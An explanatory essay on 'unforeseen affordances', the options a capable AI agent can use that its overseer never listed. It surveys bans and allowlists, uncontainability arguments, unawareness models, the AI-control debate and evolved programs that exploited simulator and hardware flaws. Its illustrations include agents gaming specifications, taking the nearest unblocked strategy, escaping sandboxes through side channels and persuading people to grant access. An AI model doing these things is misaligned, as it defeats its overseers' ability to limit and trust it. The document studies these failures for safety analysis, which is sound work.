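# Unforeseen affordances: when a capable agent uses options its overseer never listed

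## What it means for an option to be missing from an overseer's list

People usually use a list to limit what a capable system may do. A company that runs an AI agent, for instance, writes down the commands the agent may use, or the ones it may not. The list depends on somebody's idea of what the agent could do, which may be incomplete. An *unforeseen affordance* is a use the agent could make of its surroundings that the people in charge have not thought of. AI safety researchers worry about these because an agent more capable than its supervisors may also be better at finding them. Computer security has an older version of the problem, since intruders have long used systems in ways the designers never had in mind.

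An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, now often an AI model with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The *overseer* is the person, team or program responsible for keeping the agent within limits. An *option* is a course of action the agent could carry out, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The *overseer's model* is the overseer's account, written or assumed, of what the agent can do and what the results would be. An option missing from the model is usually missing from the overseer's list too, though a broadly worded rule sometimes happens to cover it.

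### Affordances, from psychology to AI auditing

In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), the psychologist Gibson says he made up the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He treated an affordance as a fact about the animal and the thing together, because what a thing offers depends on both. The surface of a pond, for example, supports a water bug but not a cow.

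Affordances exist whether or not anybody uses them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an apple, which affords eating to most humans even when nobody is hungry. Gibson thought that the natural world might hold many affordances that no animal had yet used. An overseer could therefore list everything within an agent's reach without listing what the agent can do with it. A list of those uses would have to be written for one particular agent and revised whenever the agent improved.

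AI auditors adopted the word with a slightly different emphasis. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues used "available affordances" for the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that are available to a system, such as internet access. They wrote for Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, and wanted auditors to distinguish three things that people tend to conflate as "capability". *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any imaginable affordances. *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do with the affordances it has now. *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its current situation. Their example is a language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. Adding them is a reachable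 capability but not a contextual one, because the model would first have to find a calculator.

An overseer who tests only what the agent can do at the outset will correctly record that it cannot add, but that record may be out of date a minute later. Sharkey and colleagues also imagine a dangerous system whose only contact with the world is a terminal for talking to researchers, and which persuades them to give it internet access. This thought experiment shows how a short list of permissions can leave out many capabilities that the system could reach. Their main remedy is to audit any proposal to change a system's affordances. That might work in the terminal case, since a person still has to grant the access. But when an agent gets access by itself, there is no proposal to audit.

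The word "affordance" has since entered regulation. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists a model's affordances among the sources of risk that the European Union's Code of Practice requires AI providers to examine, alongside its capabilities and propensities (what it tends to do). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives "access to tools" as the example. In this usage, the word comes close to meaning "whatever the developer has connected". Gibson's wider sense is the one that matters for missing options, because it covers any use that an environment makes possible for a particular agent, whether or not anyone arranged it.

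### Two kinds of list, and how each goes wrong

NIST, the United States standards institute, defines a *blocklist* as a documented list of specific elements that a policy blocks, and an *allowlist* as a documented list of specific elements that a policy allows. The important difference is that a blocklist permits unlisted items by default, according to CodePath's teaching guide *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, while an allowlist refuses them.

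Take an office manager who asks an AI agent to free up space on a shared drive. The manager uses a blocklist with two entries: do not delete files, and do not send anything outside the company. The agent replaces several hundred old files with empty ones of the same name. It has deleted nothing and sent nothing, and the contents are gone. The manager left a harmful action off the list. Adding "do not overwrite files" repairs that particular hole, and then the agent moves the old files into a folder that the system empties every thirty days. (AI safety researchers have a name for the option most like a forbidden one that the prohibition fails to cover: the *nearest unblocked strategy*.)

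So the manager switches to an allowlist, under which the agent may only read files, rename them and move them between a fixed set of folders. One of those folders feeds the company's public website, so when the agent moves a salary spreadsheet there, it publishes the spreadsheet. The manager had approved moving files but did not know that doing so could publish them. Similarly, in Gibson's example, a stone that serves as a missile can also be a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or a pendulum bob. Someone who permits an agent to pick up the stone has permitted the first step in all of these uses.

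The usual argument for allowlists is that an administrator doesn't need to understand as much. According to TechTarget's *whitelist (allowlist)*, a reference article for IT staff, the administrator needs no further understanding of components that are not on the list, because they are blocked by default. This advantage is often large, since three commands are much easier to study than everything a computer can do. But the administrator has to understand the permitted items thoroughly, including what they do in combination and in the environment where the agent will use them.

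A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. NIST's *Sandbox* entry describes an environment that prevents software from reaching any system resources it isn't authorised to use. A sandbox is therefore a form of allowlist, enforced by software or hardware, and it can fail in the way the manager's allowlist failed. A flaw in the enforcing software can also give the program options that aren't on the written list. Information can also leak through a *side channel*, a physical or timing effect that the design does not treat as an output, such as how long a program takes to answer. An overseer who lists every output of the system will therefore leave the side channel out.

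An overseer writes down a goal as well as a list of actions, and the goal can fail in its own way. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it.

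Specification gaming and missing options often occur together. When the agent flipped the block, it used a movement the researchers had made available to reach a result they had not considered. Krakovna and colleagues trace many such cases to assumptions about "details that simply never occurred to the designer". But either can occur alone. A pupil who copies a friend's homework games the assignment in a way every teacher expects. If an agent completes exactly the task its overseer wanted by using a colleague's password it found in an old email, it has used an option the overseer left out without gaming any specification.

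### Commands and what they can bring about

The office manager's allowlist named every command the agent could give, but it left out much of what those commands could cause. A little arithmetic shows how much a list of commands can differ from a list of their effects.

Suppose an agent has 5 commands and may take 20 steps. If it can choose any command at each step, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences. An overseer who could inspect a million sequences every second would need roughly three years to check them all. Even a full list of sequences would not show their consequences, because the same sequence has different effects in different surroundings. For example, moving a file into a folder may just tidy up one computer, but it publishes the file on another computer where that folder is public.

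However, most of the 95 trillion sequences are of no interest, many have the same result, and an overseer can sometimes dismiss all of them at once. Suppose the overseer cares only that no file outside a certain folder ever changes. If none of the five commands can change such a file, from any state the computer could be in, then no sequence of them can either, however long it is. The overseer only has to check the five commands. This is hard in practice because the check has to cover every state the computer could be in, so the overseer has to know about the folder that feeds the website and anything else in the surroundings that gives a harmless command a second effect.

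Games show the same gap between levels more simply. The rules of Go determine every legal move, so the list of moves is complete. Yet Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol, surprised human experts, as Krakovna and colleagues recall. They count it as a desirable surprise, which illustrates that an option can be unforeseen without being harmful.

In tic-tac-toe, a person can write out every move and even all the consequences, and anyone who knows the basic strategies can always hold a perfect opponent to a draw. But a program that plays the game runs on a physical machine. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, imagines a program that turns its own circuits into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player. The example is absurd as a forecast about tic-tac-toe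 programs, but it shows that a complete account of the nine squares contains no information about the electronics.

A list of options can be complete only at a particular level of description, such as single commands, sequences of commands or effects on the world. Overseers mostly write their rules about commands, which they can list in full. They mostly care about effects, though, and no one can list all of those in a *rich domain* (a setting too large and irregular to search fully).

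### Sorting the cases

An agent can do something unwelcome without using a missing option. A convenient test is to imagine giving the overseer an accurate description of what the agent would do, the day before it acted. If the overseer would have learned something from that description about what the agent could do, the option was missing from the overseer's model.

Two common failures do not pass this test. The first is rule-breaking. A driver who speeds past a working camera and pays the fine has done something that the traffic authority knew drivers could do, listed as forbidden and tried to prevent. The authority's list was fine, but its deterrent was too weak. The second is accepted risk. A supermarket that installs self-service tills knows that some customers will weigh avocados as onions, and budgets for the loss. Its decision may be unwise, but it already knew customers could do this.

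Accepted risk is the harder of the two to recognise after the event. An overseer whose agent has caused trouble may want to claim they foresaw it, to look competent, or deny it, to escape blame for having done nothing. The best evidence is a *threat model* written before the event, a statement of what the designers of a defence assumed an attacker or an agent could do.

The remaining cases can be sorted further by whether specialists already knew the route and whether it used an action the overseer had permitted. These distinctions are independent, and all four combinations occur in ordinary life.

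| | Permitted action | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists knew the route | A first-time shop owner offers a refund on any coat within a month. A customer wears one to a wedding and brings it back. Experienced retailers know the trick well. | A parent forbids a teenager to enter the study and locks it. The teenager slips the latch with a plastic card, as any locksmith could have predicted. |
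| Specialists did not know the route | A player wins a newly published card game on the first turn, with a combination of legal cards that neither the designers nor their testers had found. | A small child, under orders to stay out of a cupboard, opens its new safety latch by leaning on the drawer beside it. The manufacturer's testers had missed the fault. |

The locked study differs from the case of the speeding driver in what the overseer knew, though in both cases somebody broke a rule that had a barrier behind it. The parent had thought the teenager might get in with the key, and had hidden it, but had not thought of the plastic card.

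Which remedies could have worked depends on whether specialists already knew the route. The shop owner and the parent could have asked around. Asking would not have helped the makers of the card game, who could only have tested for longer or made sure that a first-turn win did little damage. Whether specialists knew the route also affects how much a case proves. When an AI agent uses a trick that security engineers have known for years, the case is evidence that its overseer was badly informed, but only weak evidence that capable agents find things no human knows. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to expect more discoveries that are new to everyone in time. They note that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would miss, while the poorer one would produce something closer to what the designer intended.

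We can tell whether the overseer's rules or their enforcement failed by checking whether the action was permitted. The shop owner's customer kept to the rules, so the owner needs different rules, and stricter enforcement would not have helped. Better enforcement would have worked against the teenager, since a better lock would have kept them out.

Neither question always has a clear yes-or-no answer. Specialists may know each step of a route without having seen the steps put together, or know the general type of weakness but not the specific instance. "Permitted" has to refer to the rules in force, not the overseer's wishes, so the agent that overwrote the manager's files under a blocklist used a permitted action, even though the manager would have objected. When a long route begins with permitted steps and ends with a forbidden one, the question needs an answer for each step.

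## The argument that lists fail against a more capable agent

In a group of articles for Arbital, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the theoretical case for expecting such lists to fail. He considers an agent that searches for whatever serves its goal, in a world too large and irregular for anyone to search fully. The overseer can list only the options they can conceive of. If they block those, the agent turns to options that aren't on the list, and a more capable agent finds more of them.

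For this to happen, the agent only has to be good at finding things that work. It doesn't need a grudge against its overseer or a wish to escape. But the argument holds only if every step does, and in some ordinary settings one of them fails.

### What the agent does after a ban

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of customer complaints and scores it by how many it closes and how quickly. The agent has four options.

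| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| Close every complaint unread | 10 |
| Open each complaint for a second, then close it | 9.8 |
| Merge all the complaints into one and close that | 9.7 |
| Solve the customers' problems | 6 |

The agent closes the complaints unread, so the manager forbids that. It then opens each one for a second before closing it. The manager forbids that too, and the agent merges all the complaints into one. It takes a third ban before the agent does the job the manager intended.

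The early bans achieve little because they barely lower the agent's best available score. The first two together lower it by 0.3 points, while the last lowers it by 3.7. An option that closely resembles a forbidden one usually scores nearly as well, because the ban leaves in place whatever made the forbidden option attractive. So the search tends to find the unblocked strategy closest to the forbidden one, and the intended option ranks much lower. If the company later lets the agent write to customers, the agent may find that talking them into withdrawing their complaints scores 9.6, and the manager will need a fourth ban. The manager couldn't have learned of that option by watching the agent, since the agent didn't yet have it.

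Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with early proposals to build an AI that makes people happy. If the programmers notice that the AI would give everyone heroin, and forbid it to, it is likely to find another drug or trick with much the same effect. Similarly, when a government bans a recreational drug by its chemical formula, somebody usually starts selling a slightly altered molecule. In the early 1980s, the organisers of a naval wargame changed their rules in response to fleets designed by Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, and by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a service for installing software as a message board.

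A list of bans can fail even against an agent that isn't clever. Yudkowsky imagines a very early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right-hand edge of the board. If its programmers forbid this, the queen may well go to the left-hand edge for the same reason. Chess programmers don't have to keep adding bans, because they can define checkmate exactly, and a program that gets better at finding checkmate stops wasting its queen. The complaints manager has no exact definition of a satisfied customer. Even a short term can be hard to define, as "poisonous" is, because it covers an extremely complicated set of molecules. If the score measured satisfaction correctly, the sham closures would score near zero and the manager would need no bans.

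An agent might also search less thoroughly. One that accepts any option scoring 5 or more could settle on solving customers' problems if it considered that first, but it could just as easily settle on closing the complaints unread.

### Rich domains and what they rule out

Whether a forbidden option has close substitutes depends on the setting. If a programmer forbids a tic-tac-toe program from playing in the centre, no other square serves almost the same strategic purpose, as anyone can confirm by checking the nine squares.

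Yudkowsky considers a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, only if it is large and what we know of its workings doesn't let us easily rule outcomes out. He puts tic-tac-toe on paper at the poor end of the scale, followed by chess and Go on paper, and then tic-tac-toe in the real world. Go has vastly more positions, but he ranks real-world tic-tac-toe above it because someone playing a real game can also bribe the referee or tamper with the cameras.

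Some outcomes can be ruled out even in a domain too large to list. Chemists can't list every chemical reaction, yet they can say with great confidence that no series of reactions will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions leave the nuclei of atoms unchanged. An agent far cleverer than any chemist couldn't do it with chemistry either. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects several arguments of this kind, although its own conclusions are pessimistic. It quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that we could use the laws of physics to rule out some futures even if machines came to dominate. Another argument is that the absence of visible alien visitors would be harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that even a very advanced agent could not travel that fast.

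These limits help an overseer only when they rule out the outcome the overseer wants to prevent. For example, an agent can't turn lead into gold by chemical means, but this doesn't stop it from having gold, because it could still use a nuclear reaction or buy some.

### Strategies the overseer cannot hold in mind

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when its overseer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind, usually because the agent is smarter. Arbital gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its exact moves could play at least as well by making the moves they predicted.

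Yampolskiy turns this thought into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

At most, the proof rules out predicting every decision a more capable agent makes. Even a weak chess player can often see which piece a grandmaster is about to take. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible, and he mentions work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes whose large-scale behaviour people can predict even though nobody can shortcut them in detail. More importantly, an overseer often needs to know only that an agent will never do a certain thing, and can sometimes establish this even when it can't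 predict what the agent will do. For example, everyone knew that Deep Blue's bishop would move diagonally, even though nobody could say in advance which square it would move to. The proof alone therefore doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that completely safe AI will forever be impossible.

The agent can also surprise its overseer without being smarter. It may search a part of the domain that people find hard to search, even while doing worse than a person overall. Arbital's contributors think most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are like this. If so, they are good evidence that overseers miss options, but weaker evidence about what greater intelligence adds.

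*Strong* uncontainability is a more serious condition, in which the agent uses facts the overseer doesn't have. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone from the tenth century guessing how a person from the twentieth would cool a house. The tenth-century observer might guess that they would divert a stream through the living room. Even if shown the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, the observer would not expect it to cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a compressor.

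An overseer who reviews an agent's plan will usually notice an option they had merely overlooked. A manager who reads "replace the old files with empty ones", for example, can see what is about to happen. But a reviewer in the position of the tenth-century observer can understand every instruction in the plan and still not know what it will do. That reviewer also needs the missing background facts, and may have to get them from the agent.

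We may be in the same position, since it would be odd if ours were the first generation with nothing important left to learn. The people who invented the air conditioner had the same kind of brain as people a thousand years earlier. They succeeded because they had a thousand more years of experiments and tools, made by a great many people. An agent that has spent a week in a sandbox has had no comparable opportunity to discover new physics, however well it reasons. The comparison applies better where people know little and the agent has plenty of material to learn from. Human psychology is probably the best candidate, because it is complicated and people have often found the known ways of manipulating it surprising.

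Yudkowsky proposed giving every superintelligence at least a 1/3 probability of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements follow from a standard set of axioms. He used the figure to make precise his vague claim that almost all real-world problems are rich or might be, and didn't calculate it from data. Someone who thinks a superintelligence has a two-in-three chance of being containable can accept the proposal. For an AI in a sandbox with no rich means of output, he left open whether the highest reasonable confidence in having contained it is nearer 20 or 80 per cent.

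The 1/3 is also a probability that the overseer can't survey the agent's strategies, not a probability of harm. An uncontainable agent might do nothing wrong, but the overseer couldn't show this by going through the agent's options.

### Counting the routes that remain

Suppose an overseer identifies 90 harmful routes and blocks all of them. An agent able to find 100 harmful routes, including those 90, has 10 left, while an agent able to find 10,000 has 9,910 left. The same list covers 90 per cent of what the weaker agent can find and under 1 per cent of what the stronger one can.

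If each open route independently had a one in a thousand chance of leading to serious harm, the chance that at least one did would be about 1 per cent with 10 open routes and above 99.99 per cent with 9,910.

But routes are rarely independent. Perhaps 9,900 of the 9,910 involve sending something over the internet. An overseer who disconnects the machine closes all of those at once, without knowing what any of them is, and is back to 10. The biggest weakness in the simple version of the argument is that it treats each block as if it removed one option, when one well-chosen block can remove thousands, including many that no human would have thought of. The overseer must still be right that the machine has no other connection to the outside.

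The figure of 10,000 is an assumption about the setting as well as the agent. In tic-tac-toe on paper, an agent a hundred times as capable finds no extra options, because there are none left to find. The argument is therefore strongest in settings that offer many options and where the harmful ones have little in common.

### Teaching the agent what a ban is for

The complaints agent took each ban literally. Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, suggested that an agent might instead treat a series of bans as examples and learn the general point behind them.

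Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. The owner adds a rule for blue vases, then one for red, and before long one for black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong would rather have the robot infer from the first few rules that it shouldn't break vases. The robot has to do some generalizing of this kind anyway, because even the rule about white vases has to apply in dim light and in every room of the house, and nobody writes those conditions out.

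There is reason to expect this to work in easy cases, because a learner that prefers simple explanations will tend towards "don't break vases" over a rule that lists colours. A child whose grandfather shouts about a broken white vase doesn't usually conclude that breaking the blue ones is allowed. If the complaints agent learned to close only the complaints it has solved, that rule would exclude all three sham closures. It would also exclude talking customers out of their complaints, which nobody had yet listed.

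The simplest explanation isn't always the one the overseer intended. If people reward an agent by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example as well as "do what these people want" does, and is simpler. Armstrong worried about a similar result, in which the agent learns from people's corrections that it should manipulate them. He also treated it as an open question whether an agent could generalize from a reasonable number of such rules to one as different as "don't imprison small children".

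Yudkowsky was more pessimistic. He thought a set of examples labelled by people was unlikely to pin down everything we mean by a bad outcome, so the problem would return each time the agent gained new options. He preferred to have agents work within approved kinds of strategy. Today's language models, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, make some of this look easier than it did. Most would infer from a remark about a white vase that the blue one matters too. But an agent can understand the point of a ban and still take a similar route that the ban doesn't cover, if its training rewarded it for results, so Armstrong's proposal requires the agent to act on the general rule as well as understand it.

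### What the unawareness theorem proves

Economists have a formal version of the overseer's problem. They usually represent uncertainty with a *state space*, the set of every way the world might be, and describe what a person knows by the states that person can rule out. An engineer who lists the possible failures of a machine and gives each a probability does something similar. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini asked whether such a model can represent somebody who has never thought of a possibility, in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998).

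Being unaware of something differs from not knowing whether it is true. The economist Hart, for example, was planning to have a house built and did not foresee that city regulations might forbid his driveway. He didn't know that he didn't know this, because the question had never occurred to him.

Their other example uses Sherlock Holmes and Watson. If a man breaks in at night, the dog barks. If a strange dog gets in, the cat howls. On a quiet night, Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't notice that the silence means anything, so he still thinks all three cases are possible. A standard model can describe this, but Dekel and colleagues find that it doesn't capture Watson's unawareness coherently. In the model, on the quiet night, he doesn't know that a man broke in and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, which looks like unawareness. But the rest of the model implies that he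 is aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of.

They show that the trouble is general. They ask only that unawareness should satisfy three conditions:

- A person who is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- A person never knows, of a particular thing, that they are unaware of it.
- A person who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

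Suppose an overseer is unaware of some route. By the last condition, the overseer is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first condition then implies that the overseer doesn't know that they don't know they are unaware of the route. But nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular route, so "the overseer doesn't know they are unaware of the route" is true in every state of the model. Standard models assume that people know everything that is true in every state, so the overseer must know this too. This is a contradiction, so the overseer cannot be unaware of the route in these models.

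The model still fails under weaker assumptions. Suppose only that people know whatever follows from what they know. A claim that is true in every state follows from any fact, so an overseer who doesn't know that claim can't know any facts. Dekel and colleagues also try the very modest assumption that a person who is aware of a claim knows the obvious truths about it, such as that it implies itself, and they find that anyone who is unaware of one thing must then be unaware of everything.

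An overseer who lists the possible failures in a risk assessment and divides 100 per cent of the probability among them leaves no room for a failure they haven't thought of. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may well know there is *something* they are unaware of, so adding an entry called "other" is reasonable, but the overseer still can't tell from that entry what to block.

The theorem applies to one way of writing down what people know, and Dekel and colleagues confine it to "standard" models. It does not show that any particular overseer has missed anything, that an agent would find what was missing, or that limits on an agent must fail. Dekel and colleagues also sketch a different model that avoids the problem by separating the real states of the world from the less complete states that a person has in mind. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) develops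 a more general model in which several people can be unaware of different things. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) shows that slightly weakening one key condition is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, think the theorem doesn't support its paper's title. The proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state of the model, including states that only describe someone's beliefs. Fritz and Lederman argue that the conditions are plausible only for states that represent real situations. They give a three-state model in which the conditions hold in those states and the person is still unaware of something. They also prove their own impossibility result, which applies if anyone who is aware of "A and B" must also be aware of A and of B separately. They doubt that all ordinary kinds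 of awareness work like this.

They distinguish three kinds of awareness: attending to something, having the concepts needed to conceive of it, and being able to process it. This distinction is more useful to an overseer than the dispute about the theorem. The office manager whose agent overwrote the old files had the concept of overwriting but did not attend to the possibility, so a checklist or an experienced colleague would have helped. The tenth-century observer lacks the concepts needed to understand the air conditioner, and no checklist from that time would contain them.

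Better models of unawareness don't reduce the overseer's difficulty either. The economist who writes such a model knows about every possibility in it, but a real overseer is like the person the model describes, who is unaware of some of them.

### Whether the overseer has to out-think the agent

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. On this view, it is misleading to compare an agent that finds 10,000 routes with a person who finds 90, because the person can also search with AI tools and might then find 9,950 of the 10,000.

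They also think the important question is how much power a system has, meaning how much it can change its surroundings. A very capable agent with little access has few options, however good it is at finding them. They list many forms of control that don't require naming every bad action in advance. People can monitor a system as it runs, give it only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

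This reply is strong against the claim that a list is the overseer's only tool, but weaker against the argument that lists fail against a more capable agent. If AI tools find 9,950 of 10,000 routes, 50 remain, and the agent may need only one. The overseer must also be able to trust those tools, which could be systems much like the agent. And to decide how much access a task requires, the overseer must know what the agent could do with that access.

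The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect AI to advance very quickly, accepts in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level, partly because it buys time to develop something better. The group doubts that control will be enough for systems far beyond that level. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided everyone's possible enemies into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password will probably protect you from not-Mossad but is useless against Mossad, so you would do better not to have Mossad as an enemy. Spy agencies know this, so they take great care over staff loyalty as well as computer security.

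The comparison assumes an agent that is working against its overseer. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need that assumption. An agent that merely searches for high scores can find a missing option by accident, but it isn't determined to get out and may stop at the first thing that works. Ordinary precautions could be quite effective against such an agent, even a very capable one.

To show how testing helps, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important work. Companies do generally extend trust gradually, and this should catch an agent that takes every instruction literally. It offers less protection against options that appear later. The complaints agent could pass every test and then find a new trick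 in the week it gained the ability to write to customers. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that testing and monitoring continue after deployment, and that other defences lie outside the AI system. The remaining disagreement is whether people would notice the new trick before it did much damage.

An agent might talk someone into granting it more access. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests because, they argued, humans are already near the limit of what is possible. The AI Futures writers saw no reason why the limit should fall exactly there. They also pointed out that in forecasting, the other skill Narayanan and Kapoor named, the best known performance has risen several times since the 1980s.

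*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than expert humans, including world championship debaters, even when the humans chose their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This counts against the idea that trained humans are already near the limit of persuasion. It doesn't refute the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor stated it, since they had already objected that people often give to charity willingly, and donating is very different from handing over a password.

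The AI systems produced more information than the experts, and produced it faster, which seems to be largely why they won. When the researchers held an AI to human speed and human-length messages, the experts could match it after some coaching. Producing information is a familiar tactic, so an overseer could have listed it in advance and could partly remove the AI's advantage by slowing the system down.

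## Evolved and trained programs that used flaws in their simulators and hardware

Since at least the 1990s, programs with no understanding of their surroundings have used options their designers overlooked. Most of these programs came from *evolutionary algorithms*, which search by imitating natural selection. The computer scores a starting population of candidate designs, which are often random. It then makes slightly altered copies of the best, scores those, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations.

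*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 stories about such searches from the researchers who ran them. In many of the stories, the researchers tested their designs in a simulator, because simulations usually run much faster than physical tests. Simulators have to simplify the physics, and they usually contain some mistakes as well. The search selects designs by score alone, so if a mistake raises the score, the designs that trigger it leave the most copies.

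A circuit diagram is also a simplified model. It shows which parts an engineer has wired together but leaves out most of the chip's physics. When a search tests its circuits on a real chip, their scores depend on everything the chip does, including what the diagram leaves out.

### Simulated swimmers that got energy for nothing

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures had bodies of connected blocks and small neural networks that turned their joints. Sims wanted them to evolve ways to swim. Some twitched small body parts very quickly and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds.

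His simulator calculated movement by the Euler method, which divides time into short steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well for ordinary movement, but with fast movement the errors add up. A weight bouncing on an ideal spring shows why. In reality its energy stays the same for ever. Under the Euler method, each step multiplies its energy by

1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of a step and ω measures how fast the weight bounces. If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1 per cent per step and doubles in about 70 steps. If the weight bounces ten times as fast, ωh is 1 and the energy doubles at every step. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but their twitching gained them energy through the same kind of error.

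Sims's jumping creatures used a different fault in the simulator. When they knocked two corners of their bodies together in a certain way, the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims patched the simulator, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became long enough for their lowest cells to sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which made the robots vibrate across the ground. The designers had treated the length of a time step as a technical setting, but evolution could change it by changing the robots' bodies.

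### A tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could output coordinates over an enormous range. It won many games by immediately playing a move very far away.

The opposing tic-tac-toe programs forfeited the match because they enlarged their record of the board to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed. A program that used one byte for each square would need about a trillion bytes to record a move a million squares away both horizontally and vertically. The students who wrote the losing programs had evidently assumed that nobody would play so far from the other marks, since it is a terrible move.

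The network received only the state of the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. Arbital's imaginary tic-tac-toe program needed to understand radio and bribery to win outside the rules of the game, while the program in Austin needed only a record of which networks had won.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search that ran on a real chip, a grid of cells that a computer could rewire by changing a string of bits. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells and searched for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Many people thought this impossible because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeated.

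Each circuit had a description 1,800 bits long, which allows about 10^542 different circuits. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each, trying around 250,000 in total at about five seconds per circuit. Thompson worked on another project for the two or three weeks this took.

Thompson had already adjusted the scoring formula so that circuits that simply connected the input to the output scored zero. These useless circuits had earned a little credit because of small quirks in how his equipment measured the two tones, and the search had become stuck on them.

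By generation 3,500 the best circuit did what Thompson wanted apart from a few stray spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. To work out how the circuit did it, he traced every path that led to the output and found that only about half of the cells and wires lay on one. He also wrote a program that froze cells one at a time and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Freezing certain cells made the circuit worse even though no path connected them to the output. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, effects similar to those that side channels depend on. Lehman and colleagues add that the circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperatures and depended on peculiarities of that chip.

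Thompson had hoped for something like this. He wanted the search to use the natural behaviour of silicon without the rules that digital designers follow, and he had chosen a chip that no arrangement of the cells could damage. But a complete list of the wires would have left out some of the working parts, and he couldn't have listed in advance the physical effects the circuit would use. Even afterwards, he could only suggest some likely ones.

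*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal by itself. Some of the circuits did well by picking up radio waves from nearby computers and passing on the signal. Nobody had supplied an antenna. According to a press report quoted in Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), exhaustive testing showed that a long track on the circuit board had served as one.

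An oscillator needs no incoming signal, so an overseer's list of this circuit's inputs would have been empty. FoAM's *adaptive machines* notes that the experimenters had not restricted the components to particular jobs, and that the components responded to many kinds of outside influence. It argues that only physical systems in real environments can build new sensors this way. That seems right for a search confined to a simulator that doesn't model radio waves, though the computer running the simulator is itself a physical system.

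### Moves that the designers of games had not foreseen

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s on Atari games. The algorithm made 798 variants of a neural network by adding random noise to its 1.7 million numbers. Each variant played the game, and a weighted average of the 50 best became the starting point for the next round.

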